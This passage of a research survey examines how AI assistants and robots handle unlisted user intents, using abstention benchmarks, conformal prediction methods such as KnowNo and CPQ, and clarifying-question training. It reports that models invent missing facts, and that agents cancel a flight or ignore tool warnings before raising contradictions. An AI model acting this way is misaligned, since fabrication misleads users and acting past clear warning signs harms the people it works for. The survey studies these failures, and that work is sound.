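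Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24 per cent less, on average, than the models they were based on. They often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing fact. All 20 models are now old, but *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found similar results in newer ones. It tested them on 6,069 pairs of an image and an instruction for a robot. They abstained in only 9.2 to 39.0 per cent of cases, and the GPT-5.4 models abstained less when they reasoned more.

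Agents that use tools can do harm before they abstain. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, which makes acting right in the first and wrong in the second. An agent has to get both right to score, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

On average, 17 models handled 80.6 per cent of the first kind correctly and 59.1 per cent of the second. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5 per cent of pairs. It scored 69.4 per cent when the request lacked a necessary detail, but 33.3 per cent when the request could refer to more than one action. The models were no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to report information. Seven cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

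When the problem came to light only during the task, 74 per cent of the agents that failed to stop had already received the warning sign from a tool. Together with the doubts that Kirichenko and colleagues found in models' reasoning, this suggests that models need to be taught to act on the gaps they notice, as well as to notice them.

These scores probably overstate how well systems handle missing intents. The evaluators planted each problem in the request, the tools or the surroundings, where a careful reader could find it, whereas the request to shorten the report looks complete. A benchmark may also give full marks for a clarifying question that offers the user only wrong candidates.

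### Intents that the evaluators miss

All these tests rely on someone to decide the right answer, and that person also considers a limited set of candidates. As with Saparina and Lapata's precision reward, a system that overlooks the same intents as the annotators gets a perfect score.

Measured coverage can be considerably too high when annotators miss the true intent. Suppose they identify it for 85 per cent of requests, and the assistant includes it in 90 per cent of those cases. For the other 15 per cent, the assistant includes it only 30 per cent of the time. Measured coverage is 0.90, but real coverage is 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.81. The assistant will probably do worse on the second group because intents that don't occur to annotators are also rare in the text it learned from.

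Annotators can also reject good answers, as He and colleagues found when there was only one official hypothesis. Claude scored 84.1 per cent on a set of flight enquiries, compared with 95.9 per cent for RoBERTa, partly because Claude gave sensible combinations of intents that were not on the official list. Even maths questions have this problem. For their test on mixed subjects, Kim and Jung dropped 60 of 400 questions because another option might have been valid.

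Tests written by language models are more likely to have the same gaps as the systems they test. Wilcox and colleagues had models write their Arctic questions and check them against the published papers, and no expert reviewed the questions. Language models also built the tasks in *AgentAbstain*. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and rated 94 to 98 per cent as well designed. This is reassuring about the tasks they saw, but it can't show which situations the models left out.

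Simulated users introduce further errors. In Sikes and Sreedharan's experiment, the simulated user sometimes told the robot that there were no goals beyond those on the user's list, even though the robot couldn't see the list. At other times it recited every goal, which left the model with nothing to infer and was unrealistic, because real users rarely have a complete list in mind.

He and colleagues use no reference answers. They score a set of hypotheses on whether each fits the observations, how many new cases it makes predictions about and how much the predictions differ. For example, if a rule turns 1, 10 and 100 all into 1, it may reverse the digits, divide each number by itself or always give 1. All three rules fit the observations, but for 12 the first gives 21 and the other two give 1. This kind of score would show when an assistant's five candidate intents all amount to "make it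 shorter". It would not show whether the true intent is among them, since a varied list can still omit it.

Another option is to compare the lists of two groups of annotators who work separately. For example, one group might list 40 intents for a set of requests and the other 30, with 24 appearing on both lists. A method that ecologists use to count animals would then give an estimated total of 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The groups found 46 between them, so about four would be missing. The method assumes that the groups miss intents independently. But both will tend to miss the same unusual intents, so the real total is probably higher than 50.

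Only the people who make the requests can supply intents that no evaluator has thought of. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) took a step in this direction in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* by including out-of-scope requests from a deployed system with tens of thousands of interactions a day. But a log records only what people typed, so someone still has to guess what they wanted.

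A follow-up study could ask users to write a private note about the purpose of a request before they see the answer, so that the answer doesn't influence what they say they wanted. After using the result, they could report any problems they found. The user with the forty-page report might mention the other company in the note, or might only realise on opening the summary that the price list is still there. Evaluators could then check how often the intent a user described was missing from the annotators' list. If it was missing for 30 of 200 users, the annotators missed about 15 per cent of intents, give or take 5 points, and the evaluators could use that rate to correct the coverage figure from a larger test.

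Follow-up also has limitations. A user who never notices the price list will report that everything went well, and users who reply may differ from those who don't. Detecting rare conditions requires very large samples. If one request in 500 involves something like the price list, a study of 200 users has about a two-thirds chance of including no such case.

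## Reserving probability for an unlisted intent and telling the user

If follow-up studies show that an assistant's list of possible intents omits the true one in a tenth of cases, its developer can have it assign a tenth of its prior probability to "the user wants something else". Situational confidence can warn a robot that nothing on its list fits, but reserving a probability also lets a system weigh the risk of acting. The system then has to tell the user that its interpretations may all be wrong and make it easy to supply the right one.

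### The catch-all hypothesis

The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested that scientists divide their probability between the hypotheses that someone has seriously proposed and a catch-all, the hypothesis that all of those are false. A scientist who includes the catch-all no longer assumes that one of the proposed hypotheses is right. But Bayes' rule needs a likelihood for every hypothesis, and nobody knows how probable a message is if the user wants something that nobody has thought of.

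Suppose the assistant with the forty-page report assigns a prior of 0.6 to a page limit, 0.3 to a lay reader and 0.1 to the catch-all. The user then writes "page seven can go completely". The likelihood of this message is 0.02 if the user has a page limit and 0.01 if they are writing for a lay reader. The table shows how the posteriors depend on the likelihood the assistant assigns to the message under the catch-all. Acting on the page limit is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong guess is less than the benefit of a right one multiplied by the number in the last column.

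| Likelihood under the catch-all | Page limit | Lay reader | Catch-all | Tolerable harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catch-all on the list | 80% | 20% | – | 4.0 |
| 0.01 | 75% | 19% | 6% | 3.0 |
| 0.05 | 60% | 15% | 25% | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 34% | 9% | 57% | 0.5 |

So the same message could justify going ahead or stopping to ask, depending on a number that the assistant has to guess.

The catch-all's likelihood is hard to guess because it is an average over every unlisted intent, weighted by their priors. Suppose half of the catch-all's prior belongs to users who worry about confidentiality. The client price list is on page seven, so they would send this message with probability 0.3. If the probability is 0.05 for everyone else in the catch-all, the average is 0.175. If the worried users make up only a twentieth of the catch-all, the average is about 0.06. To calculate the average, the assistant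 would have to think of confidentiality first, and then it could put that intent on the list.

Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces a debate between George Barnard and the statistician Leonard Savage, who said that a "something else" hypothesis is workable if one can honestly consider it "rather improbable". That is reasonable for common requests, where a bad guess about the likelihood under "something else" is multiplied by a small prior. It helps little with unusual requests, where the true intent may be missing more often than not.

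Ma and colleagues' early dialogue program uses a person with no specified goal as its baseline. The probability that this person would write a given message could serve as a rough likelihood for the catch-all, but the baseline describes a typical person. Few people would ever write "page seven can go completely", so that probability would be low even though the message strongly suggests one particular unlisted intent.

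### When a new intent joins the list

Suppose the assistant thinks of confidentiality after reading the message. It then needs a rule for assigning probability to the new intent alongside the old ones. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, propose splitting the catch-all into the new hypothesis and a smaller catch-all, while keeping the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities the same. They describe the catch-all with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one, which suits a hypothesis whose likelihood nobody knows.

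If confidentiality takes half of the catch-all's prior, the likelihoods above give it a posterior of 46 per cent. The page limit has 37 per cent, the lay reader 9 and the remaining catch-all 8. The page limit is still four times as probable as the lay reader. The message about page seven now supports an intent that was not on the list when the user wrote it, which makes the message "old evidence" in the sense of Wenmackers and Romeijn's title.

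Each time the assistant splits the catch-all to add a new intent, less probability remains for other unlisted intents. If every new intent takes half of what remains, the fifth one starts with a prior of about 0.003. The assistant would then expect fewer surprises after each one, even though a run of surprises suggests that more are likely. A developer would need to raise the catch-all's probability from time to time, using measured coverage.

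The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø defend the rule of keeping the ratios between old probabilities, which they call *reverse Bayesianism*. The rule can fail when a new possibility changes what an old one covers. Suppose the assistant knows of only one reason for wanting a shorter text, a page limit. It then gives "the user wants a shorter text" and "the user has a page limit" the same probability. Once it realises that some people want a short text to read on a phone, it has to give the first statement a higher probability than the second, so their ratio cannot stay at one.

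Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, ask whether Bayesian learning extends to such cases. In a summary published by Stockholm University, they say that keeping the ratios is not generally appropriate and defend a more restricted principle. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to counterexamples from the philosopher Anna Mahtani by dividing the change into two stages, in which a person first revises the set of possibilities and then extends their beliefs to it. Schipper (2025) allows someone who was never quite confident in their prior to drop it when they become aware of something new. Richard Pettigrew writes that epistemologists still have no satisfactory account of how awareness should change beliefs.

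An assistant can avoid much of this dispute if it still has the conversation. When a new intent comes up, it can set new priors for the longer list and reread every message using them. The priors will still be guesses, but the assistant does not have to keep the ratios it worked out for the shorter list.

### KnowNo's fifth option

Instead of guessing a likelihood for "something else", a developer can measure how often it turns out to be right. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 85 per cent. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to build KnowNo, a planner for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.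 KnowNo does the following:

1. A language model writes four different actions the robot could take.
2. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order.
3. The model picks the right option by its letter, and the program records the probability it gives to each letter.
4. The program keeps every option with a probability above a threshold.
5. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a person to choose.

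The researchers set the threshold using scenarios for which they know the right option. Ren and colleagues used 400, but 19 are enough to illustrate the method. For each scenario, the program subtracts the probability of the right option from 1, so a high score means the model did badly. For a target of 85 per cent, it then takes the 17th smallest score, because 17 is 85 per cent of 20, the number of scenarios plus one. If that score is 0.82, the threshold is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18.

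A new scenario of the same kind is equally likely to fall at any of the 20 ranks among these scores, so there is at least a 17 in 20 chance that its score is no higher than the 17th. When its score is no higher than the 17th, the right option is in the set. In general, with N scenarios and a permitted failure rate ε, the program takes the score whose rank is (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

This argument does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, it favoured options D and E regardless of their content. KnowNo still reached its target, but it asked for help in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent when using the main model.

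If the people who help the robot answer accurately, the guarantee about the set also covers the robot's choice of action. When the right answer is "an option not listed here" and the set includes that answer, the person says what to do instead. The guarantee does not cover objects missing from the robot's written description of the scene, or clumsy movements. In a real kitchen, the robot completed 76 per cent of its tasks against a target of 85 per cent, largely because about 14 per cent of its physical actions failed.

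The guarantee is also an average over scenarios like those used to set the threshold. A robot can meet a target of 85 per cent and still fail every user who wants something unusual, as long as those users make up no more than 15 per cent of the total. In some of these failures the robot doesn't ask a question, because the set contains only one action and it is wrong. In one kitchen scenario, a person asked the robot to put the soda in the drawer without saying which drawer, and the only option left in the set was to put the Coke in the top drawer. That happened to be right, but Ren and colleagues take it as a sign that the model is biased towards top drawers. If the person had meant the middle drawer, the robot would still not have asked.

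### Why the list limits the guarantee

Suppose the model's four actions include the right one in 85 per cent of scenarios. Without the fifth option, even a program that always kept all four would include the right action only 85 per cent of the time. No threshold can raise that to 90 per cent, because lowering the threshold only adds more of the same four actions.

*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a system chooses among labels it has seen in past data, the chance that its set contains the true label cannot exceed one minus the chance that the label is new. In one of the paper's examples, half of all new cases have a new label, so a method designed for 90 per cent coverage reaches at most 50 per cent. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier conformal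 methods for language models have the same limit, since they are valid only up to the rate at which the model produces a right answer within a few attempts.

A developer can easily overlook the limit. When the right action is missing from the list, there is no letter to mark as correct, so it seems natural to drop that scenario from the test. The program may well score 90 per cent on the scenarios that remain. If the list covers 85 per cent of cases, the program's accuracy across all cases is 0.85 × 0.90, or about 77 per cent.

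With the fifth option, the other 15 per cent of scenarios also have a right answer on the list. To reach 90 per cent overall, the program has to include "not listed" in at least a third of them, and to reach 95 per cent, in at least two thirds. If the model can tell which scenarios these are, the robot asks a few questions where they are needed. If it cannot tell at all, the program has to include "not listed" in two thirds of all its sets to reach 95 per cent, and the robot asks most of the time. The second outcome is a real possibility, because Munot's models seldom chose "none of the above" when the wrong options were plausible.

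The guarantee also depends on people marking the right option in each scenario, so the threshold will reflect any intent that they overlook.

### Retesting KnowNo on harder kitchen tasks

A robot can meet its coverage target and still ask at the wrong moments. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, each with a clear and an ambiguous version. In one pair, the clear instruction is to pour coffee into a ceramic mug. The ambiguous instruction is just to use "a mug", and the kitchen also contains a glass one. The robot should ask when the answer depends on the person's preference, but not when common sense is enough to decide, such as which appliance to use for toasting bread.

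*AmbiK* compared KnowNo and two other conformal methods with a simple prompt that had the model propose one action and label it "certain" or "uncertain". The conformal methods had a target success rate of 80 per cent. The tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models.

Most robots either never asked or always asked, whatever the type of task. For preference tasks, the researchers also compared each method's set with the set of objects a person might hesitate between. They measured overlap as the number of options in both sets divided by the number in at least one, and it was below 20 per cent for every method. The simple prompt usually captured the intended action more often than the conformal methods. Ivanova and colleagues think one reason is that the models, especially the GPT ones, scored the top option much higher than the rest, so only that option passed the threshold.

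KnowNo performed as expected on its own tasks, where the researchers measured a 79 per cent success rate with help in 80 per cent of cases. Each of those tasks has one step and only three or four objects, so the harder kitchen tasks probably explain much of the difference.

The retest does not contradict the theorem, because a robot that always asks can satisfy its guarantee, and because Ivanova and colleagues counted keywords in the proposed actions rather than completed tasks. But the guarantee is of little use to a user who has to answer a question about every mug. All four models are old, and newer ones may be better at telling clear tasks from ambiguous ones.

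### Estimating what a sample has missed

A system that finds candidates by sampling a language model can estimate how much it has not yet seen. The method goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. Suppose the assistant samples 20 interpretations of "shorten this report". Nine are about a page limit, five about a lay reader and two about an executive summary, and four more interpretations appear once each. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next sample will be something new is:

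unseen probability ≈ N₁ / t = 4 / 20 = 20 per cent

N₁ is the number of interpretations that appear exactly once and t is the number of samples. Suppose 4 out of 20 samples have an interpretation that appears nowhere else. If one sample is removed at random, there is a 4 in 20 chance that its interpretation is missing from the other 19. If the next sample is like the earlier ones, it has about the same chance, N₁/t, of being new.

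Twenty samples give only a rough answer. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a theorem that limits the chance of the unseen probability being far from its average. With 20 samples, the chance that it is at least 20 percentage points above the average is at most 45 per cent. With 200 samples, that chance is at most 0.03 per cent. The estimate also depends on which samples count as the same interpretation. A program that treats "make it shorter" and "cut the length" as different will overestimate the unseen probability.

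The more serious problem is that the estimate describes what the model might still write, not what users want. If the true intent is missing but all 20 samples take "shorten" to be about length in the same way, N₁ and the estimate are both zero. The estimate would often be falsely reassuring for Saparina and Lapata's small Qwen model, which gained little from extra samples on database questions.

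Noorani and colleagues' method, CPQ, combines the estimate of unseen probability with conformal prediction. It samples answers from a model and adds a label, "Everything Else," for any answer the model has not produced. Each sampled answer scores one minus its estimated probability, and "Everything Else" scores two minus the estimated unseen probability. As in KnowNo, CPQ uses examples with known right answers to set a threshold, and the prediction set contains everything that scores below it. Because "Everything Else" always scores at least 1, and no sampled answer scores higher than 1, the set includes "Everything Else" only when it also includes every sampled answer.

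CPQ stops sampling when the expected reduction in unseen probability from another sample becomes too small. This reduction is about 2N₂/t², where N₂ is the number of interpretations that have appeared exactly twice and t is the number of samples so far. In the example, only the executive summary appears twice in 20 samples, so a 21st sample would reduce the unseen probability by about 2/400, or half a percentage point.

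On maths word problems with a target of 95 per cent, CPQ included "Everything Else" in 16.5 per cent of its sets. Noorani and colleagues added the same label to two earlier methods, which included it in 70.4 and 61 per cent of theirs. This is a large gain, because a set containing "Everything Else" is always right but tells the user almost nothing.

Because CPQ uses known right answers to set its threshold, its overall guarantee holds even when the model misses some intents, but those answers don't identify which new requests are affected. Suppose the threshold is 1.85, and labels that score at or below it join the set. A request with an unseen probability of 0.2 gives "Everything Else" a score of 1.8, so the label joins. For the user with the confidential report, all 20 samples might agree on the same wrong answer, which would give "Everything Else" a score of 2 and keep it out. If this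 happened often enough to break the target, the threshold would rise to 2 and "Everything Else" would join every set.

A developer can do better by counting people's intents instead of a model's outputs. Xie and colleagues apply a version of the estimate to labelled past cases:

(N₁ + 1) / (n + 1)

If a developer has confirmed the intent behind 1,000 requests and 60 intents appear only once, the method gives a 61/1,001 chance, or about 6 per cent, that the next user's intent is missing from a list built from those requests. This figure includes intents that no model would ever propose. When the chance is too high to ignore, the method adds to the set a "joker" that stands for every unseen intent. Another version also uses the content of the request to decide whether to add the joker. The method assumes that future users resemble past ones and that someone has found out what each past user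 really wanted, which takes the most work.

### What each kind of signal lets the user correct

Reserving a 20 per cent probability for an unlisted intent helps the user only if the assistant acts on it. The assistant might list its interpretations, ask a question or decline to continue. The table shows what could happen next for the user worried about the price list.

| Signal | Example | Likely result for this user |
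|---|---|---|
| Listed interpretations | A short draft and a plain-language draft, each with a label | Both contain the price list, and the user has to spot it |
| Closed question | "Is there a page limit, or is this for a lay reader?" | The user picks the closer option, and a wrong intent looks confirmed |
| Closed question with a way out | The same question, ending "or something else?" | The user can object, but nothing brings confidentiality to mind |
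| Open question | "What will you use the shorter version for?" | The user probably mentions the other company |
| Abstention | "I can't tell what kind of shortening you need" | No harm yet, but the user has to work out what to add |

Listing interpretations works well for ambiguous requests, since a user can recognise the right reading more easily than describe it. Closed questions are the quickest to answer. Both depend on the list, and even a careful design that includes a catch-all option can lose it when the question is worded. KnowNo's interface may turn a set of options into a natural question. For instance, if the options are putting the peanut butter on the blue plate or on the green plate, the robot can ask whether the person likes peanut butter. If the set also includes "an option not listed here", that question leaves it out.

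Open questions do not depend on the assistant's list of possible intents, but they take the user more effort to answer, and the assistant still has to understand the reply. Abstention makes sense when a mistake would have serious consequences and the assistant has no good question to ask. A robot that lets the person name the missing action, as KnowNo does, is more helpful than one that says only "I can't do this."

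An assistant can also describe its draft instead of its guess about the user. A line such as "I kept the tables on pages seven and twelve" would show the user that the price list is still there, even if the assistant doesn't know why it matters.

### How information gain undervalues open questions

Many systems choose the question that they expect to reduce their uncertainty the most. The usual measure is *expected information gain*:

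gain = H(G) − average of H(G | answer)

G is the user's goal and H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Entropy is 0 when one goal is certain and 1 when two goals are equally likely. The average is over the answers the system expects.

Suppose the assistant considers only two reasons the user might want a shorter version, to meet a page limit or to suit a lay reader, and gives them equal probability. A closed question asking which is right would identify the reason, for a gain of 1 bit. An open question about the purpose of the shorter version might get a useless reply one time in five, so its expected gain is 0.8 bits. Asking whether anything should be hidden from an outside reader gains nothing, because users with either goal would give the same answer. The assistant therefore asks the closed question, which has the highest expected gain.

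Now suppose confidentiality is on the list with a probability of 0.2 and the other two intents have 0.4 each. A worried user who is asked the closed question picks one of its two options at random.

| Question | Gain with two intents listed | Gain with confidentiality added |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there a page limit, or is this for a lay reader?" | 1.00 bits | 0.80 bits |
| "What will you use the shorter version for?" | 0.80 bits | 1.22 bits |
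| "Is there anything the reader should not see?" | 0 bits | 0.72 bits |

The open question now ranks first, and the question about the reader scores nearly as high as the closed one. The assistant with the short list cannot detect this because it measures uncertainty only over its listed goals. If the worried user picks "lay reader", the assistant records a full bit of information and assigns all its probability to a wrong intent. Information gain also does not measure the stakes, so the harm from a leaked price list does not affect which question the assistant chooses.

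A catch-all helps only if the assistant can predict how people with unlisted goals would answer, which is the problem of the unknown likelihood again. A developer could instead train a model on conversations in which the true goal is known. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a question according to how much the user's answer raises the probability that the model gives to the written true goal:

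reward = average log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − average log P(goal | conversation)

The averages are over the words and word fragments in the goal. The model can score any goal that someone can write down, so it does not need a list of possible goals. In simulated customer service, where agents handle vague requests about shop orders and flights, this training raised the success rate by 3.7 per cent on average across five agents and added only 0.3 steps per task. In one comparison, a small model asked 4.2 times per task before the training without improving success. After the training, it asked 1.3 times and success rose from 15.4 to 17.8 per cent. Rewarding questions that another language model rated as good lowered success to 13.2 per cent.

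Two features of the training limit how much it helps with missing intents. First, the simulated user reveals information only if the question is specific and relevant. This stops the model from earning rewards with vague questions, but it also discourages the open question that would have helped with the confidential report. Second, the model decides whether to ask after it sees the result of an action, often a failed one, but a mistake like emailing a price list to another company doesn't produce an error message to prompt a question.

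*IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to ask clarifying questions before it starts a long research task, where a misunderstanding could waste half an hour of work. In one example, a product manager asks for a report about research agents but cares only about commercial ones. The trained agent uncovered more of what users wanted than the question-asking steps built into commercial products, which often elicited too little. A fixed list shapes this agent's questions too. The simulated user has a set of intents derived from the original request and the report's scoring criteria, and the program penalises questions that are too unlike any of them, so the agent learns not to ask about things the researchers did not list.

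### Whether models ask when they notice a problem

Without special training, language models seldom ask for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 general-knowledge questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. A question like "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because the answer depends on the film version. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. But when they simply had to answer, none asked for clarification on more than about 5 per cent of those. Giving the models retrieved Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate but their clarifying questions even rarer.

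Su and Cardie conclude that models can detect the ambiguity but don't signal it, and suggest that training rewards answering more than expressing doubt. The gap is real but may be smaller than these figures imply. Most of the models were noticeably worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, so they tended to call too many questions ambiguous. A model that does this will label most ambiguous questions correctly even if it can't distinguish them very well from clear ones. All ten models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also from earlier generations.

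Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, found much the same default behaviour in six other models, which asked for clarification or abstained on only 3 per cent of questions. They then tried to make the models use their own uncertainty. Each model answered a question ten times, read its answers and chose what to do. It was supposed to ask the user if the answers reflected different readings of the question, abstain if they contradicted each other about the facts, and answer if they agreed.

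The best version for each model, which ran the same procedure again after any clarification, raised accuracy by an average of 18.5 percentage points. This figure excludes questions on which a model abstained, so part of the gain comes from skipping hard ones. Abstention is meant to skip such questions, but users would still have to find the answers elsewhere.

The models were much better at detecting that an answer was likely to be wrong than at identifying why. Qwen3-14B's ordinary answers were right for 68.5 per cent of the questions it chose to answer directly, 16.5 per cent of those it chose to clarify, and 12.2 per cent of those on which it abstained, so it was clearly right not to answer the last two groups directly. But 61.3 per cent of the questions it clarified were ambiguous, only slightly more than the 53.7 per cent of those it answered directly. Some models attributed their own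 errors to ambiguities that did not exist. For example, when their answers named several actors for one role, they asked which adaptation of the film the user meant, although there was only one.

This kind of mistake matters less for intents than for facts, because a user can usually answer a question about what they want even if the assistant asks it for the wrong reason. Agreement among the assistant's answers is more dangerous because, as Baan and colleagues note, consistent answers can still be wrong. If an assistant following this procedure produced ten summaries of the forty-page report and all of them kept the price list, it would go ahead.
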